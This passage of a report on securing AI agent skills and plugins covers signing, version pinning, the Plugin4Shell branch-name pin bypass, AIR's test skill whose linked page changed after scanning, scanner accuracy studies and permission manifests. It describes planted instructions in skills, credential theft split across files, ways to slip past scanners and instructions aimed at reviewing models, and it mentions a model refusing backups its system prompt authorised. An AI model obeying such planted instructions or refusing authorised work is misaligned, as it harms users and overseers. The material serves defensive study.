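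A better test would compare infections on similar computers with and without a rule that blocks unsigned programs. The nearest historical case is the High setting in Office 2000, but its silent block probably prevented more infections than the signatures did.

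## What would signing and pinning do for instruction packages?

A signature ties a file to a publisher, and a pin fixes an installation to one exact version. Both work on a SKILL.md file just as they do on a program, because they operate on the file's bytes. How much they would help depends on whether registries and agents check them, and on which attacks they can stop.

### What exists now

Signed skills seem to be rare. *Agent Supply Chain Integrity*, a guide published as a skill in GitHub's awesome-copilot collection, says agent plugins have no equivalent of Sigstore or of npm's provenance records, which show where a JavaScript package came from. Metere, however, writes that most agent software treats a signature plus clearance as enough for trust. Neither source is a survey of registries, so some registries may well check signatures, but the two main package formats don't provide for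 them.

The Agent Plugins 1.0 specification, published in August 2026, allows ten top-level fields in a plugin's manifest (the file that describes it), and none is for a hash or a signature. If an author adds a field called "signature", a conforming agent must report it as unknown and ignore it. The author's name and email address are optional, and an agent isn't allowed to reject a plugin just because the address isn't real. The version field helps an agent notice updates, but two different packages can both be labelled 1.2.0.

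One rule does require agents to refuse any package file whose path leads outside the plugin's own folder, so a plugin can't use a link to pass off one of the user's private files as part of itself. The rule doesn't restrict what a plugin's program does once it is running. An agent's maker could define its own signature format in a part of the manifest reserved for extensions, but other companies' agents would ignore it.

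It is reasonable to keep hashes out of the manifest, because an attacker who can change a package's files can also change a hash stored beside them. The draft discovery convention described earlier puts the hash in the publisher's listing instead. Plugin marketplaces, which are catalogues that tell an agent where to fetch each plugin, can also include a Git commit hash in each entry. This is a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of a repository.

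This kind of pinning is already available, but marketplaces don't have to use it. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plugin updates have no version pinning or content hash, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is then on the repository's default branch. This warning presumably applies to plugins that the marketplace hasn't pinned.

Teams can also do some of this themselves. The awesome-copilot skill has the agent hash every file in a plugin, save the hashes in INTEGRITY.json, and later hash the files again and compare. A team would need to keep a copy of that file where an attacker can't edit it.

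### What researchers propose

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a signing protocol modelled on Sigstore as future work. The protocol would also let anyone rebuild a package from its source and check that the result matches. Rebuilding is useful for compiled programs but adds little for a prose skill, because the published text is the source.

According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), even a working Sigstore for skills would record who signed a package but not which registry distributed it. A package uploaded to two registries would have the same signature on both. This matters in a dependency confusion attack, where an attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the name of a company's private package, hoping that the company's software fetches the public one instead. The attacker's package can have a valid signature.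 If registries also provided cryptographic evidence of distribution, a company could tell its agents to accept a package only from its own registry.

Other researchers want packages to carry evidence about behaviour. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sketches a design in which a package's author ships a summary of what each script can do, along with proofs that a computer can check. The agent's software checks the proofs at startup, which removes the need to trust whoever produced them. This approach suits scripts better than prose. Metere would base how often the agent interrupts its user on the skill's level of verification. The agent would ask before every irreversible action when using an unverified skill, but only before going beyond the powers covered by the verification when using a verified one.

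### Four threats

Suppose that every registry offered signatures and pins and every agent checked them properly. They would still protect against some attacks much better than others:

| Threat | Does a signature stop it? | Does a pin stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone alters the file on its way to the user | Yes, if the agent knows who should have signed it | Yes, if the hash arrives by a separate route |
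| An attacker hijacks the author's account and publishes a bad update | Only if the attacker can't also sign as the author | Yes, until someone moves the pin to the bad version |
| A hostile author publishes under a valid identity | No, though it links the author's packages together | No, if the pinned version is already harmful |
| The file stays the same but sends the agent to a web page that changes | No | No |

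Signing and pinning both work best against alteration in transit, which is probably the least important of the four threats. Registries and code-hosting sites already use encrypted connections, which prevent most such tampering. A signature would still help if someone broke into the registry, or if a colleague sent the skill as a ZIP file.

Hijacked accounts are a more serious problem. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, an earlier AIR project took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. If an attacker controls a repository but not the author's signing account, the next version will have the wrong signer or none. An agent that has stored the previous signer's identity can refuse the update. If the attacker also controls the signing account, the malicious update will pass this check.

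A pin protects users in both cases, because the old version stays in place no matter who signs the new one. But it also holds back good updates, including security fixes, so somebody has to review each new version and move the pin. A marketplace that moves pins automatically only delays a bad update, though the delay can help if other people discover the problem first.

A hostile author can sign harmful instructions as easily as harmless ones. Pinning helps existing users if the author publishes a harmless version first, as the attackers behind the cloned skills on skills.sh did. Anyone who had pinned a clone before it became harmful would have kept the harmless version, but anyone who installed it afterwards would have pinned the harmful one.

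Signing and pinning don't stop the attack through the changing web page, because it doesn't change the signed file. One partial remedy is to put the page's hash in the skill and have the agent refuse the page if the hash no longer matches. Browsers can already check scripts from other sites this way. A hash check would work for a fixed reference document but not for a page that must stay current, such as a price list. For many skills, it is simpler to copy the page into the package, where reviewers can read it.

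### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, AIR reported getting a fake skill, which it had built as a test, past scanners. As Constantin describes it, the company put the skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill contained no malicious code but pointed agents to an outside web address, and AIR changed the page at that address after the skill had passed its scans. The new page was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

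AIR says that every scanner it tested, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. News reports attribute the number to the company, and no independent count seems to exist. AIR's wording has become stronger over time. In its September report, the company says it "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents, which is a bold description of collecting email addresses, even if a real attacker could have asked for much more. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it benefits from alarming results.

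The method is more credible than the total, because criminals used a similar one in the 37 ClawHub skills that OpenSourceMalware found. A signature on AIR's skill would have correctly identified AIR, and a pin would have shown that the skill hadn't changed, so neither would have given an agent a reason to stop.

### Plugin4Shell

AIR's other 2026 case is a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI implemented pinning. The company published it on 17 September under the name Plugin4Shell. All four agents asked for the pinned snapshot of a plugin but never checked that they had received it.

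The attack relied on how Git looks up names. A branch is a named line of development whose contents can change, and it can have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git uses the branch when a name could mean either. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a branch named after the pinned hash, put different code in it and make that branch the repository's default. The agent then installed the attacker's code and reported a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right snapshot but then switched to a temporary Git name, which an attacker's branch could also take over.

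The agents could have detected the swap by comparing the snapshot they ended up with against the pin, because nobody had broken the hash. Constantin describes the fix as a single line of code.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click", which is true only for people who have already installed the plugin and let it update automatically. Sakis (2026) says in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. In AIR's scenario, the attacker first submits a clean plugin, which passes review. The attacker then publishes a harmless update and, once the marketplace has pinned it, creates the misleading branch. The next automatic update installs the malicious code.

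AIR told all four vendors in June, and their responses differed:

| Agent | Was it fixed? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Yes, in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but left it out of the release notes |
| Codex | Yes, in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found by 27 September | GitHub said that the flaw didn't affect the service |
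| Gemini CLI | No | Google said on 4 August that it was retiring the product and wouldn't patch it |

The dates come mostly from AIR's timeline, which Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared with the vendors' public pages. OpenAI's changelog also supports AIR's account of the flaw. This makes the Plugin4Shell flaw better established than the claim about the 26,000 agents, though for Claude Code the evidence is still what Anthropic told AIR.

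GitHub's defence is partly right. Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026) reports that a spokesperson pointed to GitHub's rule against branch names that look like commit hashes. That rule blocks the main version of the attack for plugins hosted on GitHub. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, such as Bitbucket, and AIR says these remain exposed. The rule doesn't help with Gemini CLI's version of the flaw either. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's own documentation describes a pinned installation as immune to branch moves, but this wasn't true for plugins hosted outside GitHub.

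The flaw probably endangered far fewer people than the millions of affected agents in AIR's headline, though that figure may be a fair estimate of how many people used the flawed software. In every case, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository, and for three of the four agents the plugin also had to be hosted outside GitHub. Sakis, citing The Register, says nobody knew of a real attack when AIR published.

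An author's signature might not have caught the swap, because the attacker controls the repository and may be the author. A signature from the marketplace would have caught it, provided the agent checked the signature against the files on disk after installing them. The marketplace would sign only the version it had reviewed, so the attacker's code would have no valid signature. Like Apple's ticket for notarized programs, this signature would show whether the files match the reviewed version, which is more useful than knowing who wrote the skill. Its value would still depend on the quality of the marketplace's review.

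A company can also distribute its own reviewed copies of plugins instead of fetching them from their authors' repositories. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* announces a private repository product for agent plugins. An outside author can't rename a branch in a repository the company controls, but the company has to bring in updates itself.

### When the model changes

A signature can remain valid after the review behind it no longer applies, because an agent may act differently on the same text when its model or harness changes. In SKILLHARM, some of the attacks succeeded far less often in Claude Code than in OpenCode, so someone who tested a poisoned skill only in Claude Code could have signed it in good faith.

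*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) cites a 15% loss in task performance when a skill runs on a model that doesn't suit it. It proposes that each skill carry a record of its origin, the models it works with and the tools it may call, and that the agent enforce this record when it loads the skill. If a reviewer's signature also covered the record, the agent could detect a switch from the reviewed model to another and warn the user or ask for a new review.

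Such records are hard to keep current. Developers release new models every few months, and a registry with a million skills can't retest them all each time. If agents refused every skill without a fresh review, people would either stay on old models or turn the check off. Staying on an old model could make them less safe, since newer models may refuse more attacks. It seems more practical to retest only the few hundred most popular skills and those that handle money or confidential data.

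Pinning the model along with the skill would not guarantee consistent behaviour, because it would still vary between runs and the provider can retire the pinned model.

### Authors who are not programmers

Signing would be a burden for authors such as the lawyer with the contract checklist, who would have to learn what a signing key is, keep one safe and sign again after every correction. Colleagues who adapted the checklist for their own clients would break the signature, even though adapting it is sensible. Some people would email the text around instead, and the company would lose track of who was using which version.

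Better tools can remove most of this work. With a system like Sigstore, the author only needs to log in. A registry could go further and automatically sign every skill an author uploads from their account, so the author never sees a key. Experience with software registries suggests this would increase the number of signatures. But anyone who took over the account would also get signatures automatically.

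Inside a company such as Brainlabs, which already reviews every skill, the reviewer could sign the approved version instead. The marketing staff who write skills wouldn't need to do anything new, and agents could reject unsigned skills. Local edits would still have to go back for approval. This is probably too much trouble for a house style guide, but it seems reasonable for a skill that sends invoices.

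### Accountability and fast removal

Even if signatures stop few attacks directly, supporters can still argue that they help defenders respond. A signature shows which packages came from the same publisher, so defenders who find one malicious skill can look for the rest and remove them faster.

Linking packages from the same publisher is useful, but a registry can often do it without signatures. ClawHub already knew that one account had uploaded more than 300 malicious skills. Signatures would help most when a publisher uses several registries or when people share copies outside any registry. They wouldn't necessarily identify the culprit, since criminals can sign under stolen identities, as Fox Tempest's customers did. Criminals could also use a new identity for each package, though obtaining a convincing one takes some effort.

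The case for fast removal is stronger. When Vercel and Microsoft took down the cloned skills on skills.sh, the copies on users' computers remained. JetBrains, which makes programming editors, could do more about a set of malicious plugins that worked as advertised but also stole the keys developers entered for AI services. It marked the plugins as broken on its servers, which disables them on each user's computer the next time the editor restarts.

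An agent could do the same by checking a list of withdrawn skills each time it starts. The list would need to identify skills by their hashes as well as their names, so that renaming a folder wouldn't bring a skill back. It would also have to override pins, because careful users who pin versions would otherwise keep a harmful one longest. If the agent can't reach the list, the agent's maker has to choose between letting skills run unchecked, as Windows did with certificates, and blocking them when people are offline.

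None of this requires authors to sign anything, although the agent needs to know that the list itself is genuine. Changing one character would give a malicious skill a new hash, so attackers could return quickly. Blocking the publisher's signature as well would make them find a new identity each time. Removal also comes too late for anyone whose passwords the skill has already sent out. It helps people whose agents haven't yet used the skill, but there may often be nobody else to warn, because nearly half of the skills on skills.sh have been installed only once.

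## Can scanners tell harmful instructions from useful ones?

Signatures and pins don't show whether a skill is safe, so registries use scanners, which inspect a package and report whether it looks harmful. Scanners find malicious skills, including many that people had missed. But they also flag a great many harmless ones, and different scanners seldom flag the same skills.

### Three ways to inspect a skill

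The oldest method is pattern matching. The scanner compares a skill's files with a list of known warning signs, such as the hash of a known virus or a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. This is fast and takes little computing power, and a person can look up which rule caused an alarm. But it finds only what someone has written a rule for. According to *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can evade it by rewriting the code, doing the same thing through an ordinary system tool or a third-party library, or putting the harmful step in prose.

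A scanner can instead have a language model read the skill and compare its instructions with its stated purpose. Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill for fixing remote-access problems. Its SKILL.md instructs the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks fairly ordinary, and the theft becomes clear only when someone reads all three together. A model can read them together, but an attacker can mislead it by describing the theft as routine or by including instructions for the reviewing model.

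The third method is to run the skill in a sandbox and record what happens. Disguising the code doesn't help an attacker much, because the sandbox records a connection to an outside server no matter how the script is written. But the record covers only that run, so it misses harm that a skill is written to delay. If the skill is written in prose, the result also depends partly on which model the tester chose.

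Koc and colleagues think sandbox tests give the most accurate signal but would be hard to run across a whole registry. There is little evidence on how well these tests work in practice. Wang and colleagues tested a tool with a sandbox stage, taken from the earlier study of 98,380 skills, and it caught only 9 of 100 malicious skills. They mainly blame the tool's first stage, which uses simple rules to select skills for closer inspection. The tool's makers had also built it for a survey rather than everyday scanning.

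All three methods examine a package at one moment, so none would have caught the later change to the web page behind AIR's test skill. VirusTotal also reports that some malicious skills contain instructions hidden from reviewers. Software can easily find some hidden text, such as the invisible characters in the Rules File Backdoor.

### How often scanners agree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each public skill on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The scanners were a pattern matcher for code and text, VirusTotal, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which combines rules with a language model. The researchers counted a skill as flagged if a scanner marked it suspicious or malicious.

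All three scanners flagged the same 468 of the 67,453 skills (0.69%). At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, and 29,153 of those (81.9%) were flagged by only one.

The scanners disagree somewhat less than these figures suggest. All three left 47% of the skills unflagged, which is also a form of agreement. The pattern matcher flagged only 6.6% of skills, so all three could not have flagged more than that. They all flagged 468 skills, nearly three times the 167 or so expected if each had flagged skills independently at its actual rate. SkillSpector, which flagged 49% of the registry, accounted for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

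The tools disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware and for web addresses with a bad reputation. SkillSpector flags skills that could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, even without signs of bad intent. It gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, because the skill uses the login from the user's desktop app. The skill does this openly, and ClawHub rated it clean.

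ClawHub's own verdict comes from a language model, usually GPT-5.5, which receives the three scanners' results along with information about the publisher. The scanners' flags line up with that verdict in an odd way:

| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by the pattern matcher | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
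| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged a smaller share of the malicious skills than of the clean ones. Koc and colleagues explain that most of the evidence against the malicious skills was in bundled programs, which SkillSpector doesn't fully examine. That explains why it flagged few malicious skills, but not why it flagged a larger share of the clean ones. The researchers counted missing and failed scans as "not flagged", so part of the reason may be that SkillSpector never finished scanning some of the 206 malicious skills.

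The verdicts aren't a reliable answer key either, because no person checked them for this dataset and the model had already seen the scanners' results. Some "malicious" verdicts also reflect the registry's policy. For example, ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser tool that openly offers to get past CAPTCHAs, though the tool may not harm its user.

It is hard to judge a skill by what it does. For example, SkillSpector warned about data leaving the computer for 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues point out that many useful skills have to send data somewhere, such as one that summarises emails and posts the summary to a chosen channel. The warning is still slightly more common among suspicious skills (3.9%) than clean ones (2.9%), because there are more clean skills in total, but a difference that small is of little use for deciding about any one skill.

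In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh and found a similar lack of agreement. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, and in 72% of those cases only one did. All five flagged just 33. Across skills.sh and ClawHub, individual scanners flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills.

Even the same scanner can flag very different shares of skills at different times. Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, but in the data from 31 May the figure was only 8%. The registry grew several times larger between the two collections, and the scanning may have changed too. Quoting either figure as the share of dangerous skills on ClawHub would be very misleading.

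### Checking a skill against its repository

Most skills outside ClawHub come from GitHub repositories, which often contain larger projects. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks suspicious by itself, but not in a project for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many scanner warnings such context could explain.

The researchers randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analyser had rated high risk. They could download the repository for 2,887 of these. A language model then read parts of the skill, the README and up to three other files, and judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. The researchers also scored each repository's age, activity and popularity.

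The check left only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) suspicious. Two scanners had agreed on every case, so the result suggests that agreement between scanners isn't strong evidence of malice. The check cost about one cent per case, or a fifth of a cent when the system could reuse earlier work.

But the check probably cleared some skills that it shouldn't have. The 15 are skills that fitted a suspicious-looking repository. This definition leaves out a harmful skill in an otherwise respectable project, such as one an attacker adds after taking over a developer's account. In another 121 cases, the repository gave the skill little support, but the researchers didn't count these as suspicious. An attacker can also build a convincing project around a harmful skill, or copy a real project.

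To validate the method, two reviewers looked at 18 of the repositories and judged all of them harmless. If 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still have contained none about one time in twenty, so this check can't rule out a fairly high rate of malicious repositories. The study also left out ClawHub, which hosts its own skills and was the target of the largest known campaign.

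Repositories can also change hands. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have recreated under the same names. People had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers from using them.

### Results depend on the test set

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or harmless. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the largest such collection, with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Attackers had published 703 of the malicious skills on ClawHub. A language model with its safety refusals removed wrote another 3,214, and the remaining 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners.

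The 703 real skills are very similar. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86% used a false prerequisite like those in the ClawHavoc campaign. The researchers classify the large majority as code attacks. They added the synthetic skills to cover kinds of attack that are rare or absent among the real ones, especially text-only attacks.

The team ran each synthetic skill with an agent in a sandbox and kept it if the expected behaviour appeared. For text attacks, they also kept skills whose instructions the agent noticed and refused. Some of the synthetic text attacks therefore never worked, although a good scanner should still flag them.

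| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Pattern matching | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

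The scanners that use a language model catch far more harmful skills, but they wrongly flag between a sixth and a third of the harmless ones. This happens because harmless skills also install software, run commands and request passwords.

Most of the tools were worse at catching text attacks than code attacks. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but 74.8% of text attacks, and Cisco's rules alone caught 46.9% of code attacks and 18.7% of text attacks. Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of text attacks, so the paper's results don't support the abstract's claim that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on them.

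The ranking changes a lot on the 703 real skills alone. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of them, more than AI-Infra-Guard's 74.0%, because most of these skills led to ordinary malware. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. A registry that tested scanners only on past attacks might choose VirusTotal and then miss most attacks of other kinds.

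VirusTotal's results probably overstate its accuracy for two other reasons. Guo and colleagues found the real skills through public reports of attacks, so antivirus companies had had time to learn about them. The harmless skills were ClawHub's most downloaded ones, which had already passed screening that includes VirusTotal, so it was unlikely to flag many of them.

Combining tools didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues added a scanner for ordinary software packages and a prompt-injection detector to one of the two best skill scanners. When all three had to agree before a skill was flagged, the combination wrongly flagged only 1.2% to 1.6% of harmless skills, but it caught only about 36% of malicious ones.

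### A scanner that follows the data

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with MalSkills, a tool that traces what happens to sensitive data. It first lists the sensitive operations in all of a skill's files, such as reading a password or contacting a server. It then works out how data passes between them and uses fixed rules and a language model to judge the whole chain. In the troubleshooting example, it would link the cloud credentials in the settings file to the upload in the script.

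On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. Without the language model in the final step, false alarms rose from 5 to 49. So a model can reduce false alarms if it judges evidence that other software has already gathered. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the default GPT-5.3 model, MalSkills caught only 70 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones.

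The team then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 of these as malicious. Of the 400, 262 were in ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all say they already scan their skills. These results show fairly clearly that malicious skills get past the registries' scanners, although the registries hadn't yet confirmed the findings when the paper came out.

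The 220 wrongly flagged skills were 0.15% of those scanned, compared with 5% in the smaller test. Popular skills may do more things that look risky than the typical skill in a registry. Nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed in the full scan, because reviewers checked only the skills it flagged. In the smaller test, it missed some skills whose documentation directed people to outside downloads, the main method in the ClawHub campaign.

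### Language models as reviewers

A simpler approach is to show a skill to a general-purpose model and ask whether it is safe. Schmotz and colleagues tried this with the skills from SKILL-INJECT. The models approved 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the poisoned ones.

The models did much worse when a company rule permitted the added instruction. Most still rejected the skill, except Google's Gemini models and one of OpenAI's smaller models. When acting as an agent, Claude Opus 4.5 had also refused to make backups that its system prompt authorised. The models had apparently learned to recognise instructions that look like attacks, but not to consider who had authorised them.

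Newer models are better at finding planted instructions. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 165 poisoned skills from SKILL-INJECT. Claude Sonnet 5 found the planted instruction in all of them, and three other models found it in at least 98%. To succeed, a model had to point to the planted instruction itself, which is harder than flagging the skill for any reason. The researchers couldn't include Claude Fable 5 because its cybersecurity safeguards stopped every run.

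Sonnet 5 also flagged 45 of 130 skills that were probably harmless (35%). Human reviewers agreed that 74 of its 87 individual findings were real weaknesses, such as unnecessary access to accounts, but saw no sign that any of the skills was malicious. An honest skill author would want to know about such weaknesses, but a registry that blocked every flagged skill would remove about a third of its harmless ones.

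### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 0.16% of skills are malicious, the share that the study of 98,380 skills confirmed. Suppose also that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In a registry of 100,000 skills:

- 160 skills are malicious, and the scanner flags 152 of them.
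- 99,840 skills are harmless, and the scanner flags 4,992 of them.
- The scanner raises 5,144 alarms in total, and 152 of them, or 3%, are right.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each alarm, the 5,144 alarms would take more than 850 hours, or about five months of full-time work. After a few hundred false alarms, many reviewers would start to dismiss alarms too quickly, much as people did with macro warnings. The scanner would also have missed eight malicious skills, which might now be marked as having passed.

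The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common malicious skills are, and 0.16% is probably too low an estimate. At the 8% that Koi found on ClawHub in mid-February, 62% of the same scanner's alarms would be right. Scanning is therefore most useful during a large campaign, when a registry also has the most to gain from acting quickly.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few malicious skills. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a scanner that caught all of them but still flagged 5% of harmless skills would again be right in only about 3% of its alarms. For half its alarms to be right, the scanner in the example could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of harmless skills. MalSkills achieved roughly that rate on the seven registries, and 65% of its alarms were right. With the false-alarm rate that Sentry's full mode had on MalSkillBench, fewer than 1% of its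 alarms would be right.

### Where scanning is useful

Automatic blocking makes sense where false alarms are very rare, as with exact copies of known malware and links to known malicious servers. Pattern matching can catch these and takes little computing power. It would have stopped many of the repeated uploads in the ClawHub campaign once researchers had identified the first few, but it does little against a new attack. Attackers can also download several of these scanners and keep changing a skill until it passes.

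Less certain alarms can help people decide what to read first. In Holzbauer and colleagues' study, 755 of the skills they checked on skills.sh had more than 1,000 installs, and at least one scanner had flagged 122 of those. A small team could read those 122 in a few days. It would still need to sample popular skills that no scanner had flagged, since some attacks get past every scanner.

False alarms are also easier to handle inside a company. If a company uses 50 outside skills and a model flags a third of them, someone has to read roughly 17 of them. That person, unlike a public registry, can find out who owns the backup server. A skill that handles payments or client files is probably worth reading in full even if no scanner has flagged it.

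Authors can use scanners to find weaknesses before they publish, provided that the warnings are informative. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a scanner rule that looks for skills with complementary descriptions. In the paper's library of 163 skills, the rule flagged 301 pairs, largely because their descriptions shared common function words. It flagged none of the 20 pairs with the most similar descriptions. An author who has to dismiss 301 such warnings will probably read the next one less carefully.

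## Can an agent be held to what a skill needs?

Scanners have to predict what an agent will do after it reads a skill. A company can avoid some of that guesswork by limiting what the agent can do, whatever the skill contains. If an agent has no network access while it follows a skill for editing slides, a planted upload instruction fails even if every scanner missed it and the agent tries to obey. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the privileges its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975. For skills, the first difficulty is finding out what the job requires, because authors don't have to declare it.

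### One approval and an optional field

Someone who installs a skill sees a description and perhaps reads the text. Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what that person approves and what the skill can then do. The user has agreed to the actions the skill declares, but the single approval at installation lets the skill direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do, unless the agent asks again.

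The skill format has one field, allowed-tools, that looks like a list of permissions. In December 2025 Willison (2025) described the specification as heavily under-specified and quoted its warning that support for this field may vary between agents. It varies a lot, according to Li and colleagues' comparison and two sets of product documentation, Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* and Docker's *Skills*:

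| Where the skill runs | Effect of listing a tool in allowed-tools |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | The agent can use that tool without asking, and every other tool stays available |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents | None |
| Docker Agent, when the skill runs as a separate sub-agent | The sub-agent loses the inherited tools that aren't on the list |

In Claude Code, the field loosens control. Anthropic warns that a skill in a project folder can use the field to grant itself broad access once the user trusts the folder.

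Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that does take tools away. But the restriction ends when the user sends the next message, while the skill's text stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. A planted instruction to act once the user confirms the final version would take effect after the restriction had ended. A hostile author would leave the field out anyway. It also isn't part of the shared standard, and claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain it.

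Some of a skill's commands don't go through the model. In Claude Code, an author can embed a command that runs before the model sees the text, and the output replaces the command. Administrators can turn this off. Docker never runs such commands from skills fetched over the network.

### SkillGuard's permission manifest

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permission manifest modelled on the one every Android app includes. The manifest lists what a package may read, run or contact, and the system enforces it. Each entry names a capability, such as writing files or sending data to a website, and specifies whether to allow it, ask the user or deny it. An entry can also limit the capability, for example to one folder.

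The researchers checked their vocabulary of permissions against 1,260 skills from the registry SkillsMP. They found explicit instructions to act on some resource, such as a file or a website, in 784 of the skills. The vocabulary covered all but one of the 1,408 resources they recorded. But about three-quarters of the permissions they rated were in the two riskiest levels, "dangerous" and "system". SkillGuard is designed to prompt the user for dangerous permissions, so users would probably see many prompts in normal use.

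The checks happen while the agent works:

1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the manifest's entries to the session's permissions.
2. Before each tool call, a hook works out which capability the call needs and looks for a matching entry.
3. If the call is a shell command, a second model reads the command and any script it runs, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks those too, and blocks the command if this analysis fails.
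4. SkillGuard lets the call through, asks the user or blocks it.

The third step is needed because the instruction "run this script" doesn't show what the script does. It is also a weak point, because the second model has to predict the behaviour of code that an attacker may have written to mislead it.

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SKILL-INJECT, the earlier benchmark of planted instructions. Each case had an ambiguous version and an obvious one. Two researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the clean skills, and could run the skills to see what they needed. The manifests contained 171 permissions, or 7.4 per skill, which implies that the 50 cases came from about 23 skills.

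| Agent and model | Ambiguous attacks that succeeded, without and with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

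Successful attacks fell by a little under half, from 108 to 58. All of the lost tasks were in Codex, which completed 98% of its tasks without SkillGuard and 78% with it. The researchers call this decrease slight, but a user who saw one task in five fail would probably switch SkillGuard off. Codex probably lost these tasks because the manifests left out permissions the work needed. The researchers counted completed tasks only in runs with an ambiguous planted instruction, so SkillGuard's effect on task completion with clean skills is unknown.

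With SkillGuard, the agents also used about 25% more tokens on average. Codex took nearly twice as long, because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal. Claude Code finished faster than before, since it usually stopped when blocked.

Nobody measured the extra prompts. The test software approved every request that the manifest covered, and Pan and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a real user might refuse some of those requests. That is right as long as SkillGuard blocks every undeclared action, as it did in the tests. But one passage in the paper describes SkillGuard asking the user about undeclared actions. A user who clicks yes out of habit would then let through attacks that the tests counted as stopped.

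The results apply best to a good skill that someone has tampered with, because in these tests honest people wrote the manifest before the attack was added. A criminal who publishes a skill also writes its manifest, and can request network access "for backups". With a stranger's skill, the manifest mainly gives a reviewer a short list of things to question.

### A presentation skill without network access

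Suppose a company installs a skill for editing presentations and gives it these permissions, in an invented notation:

```
read     .pptx files in the project folder
write    .pptx files in the project folder
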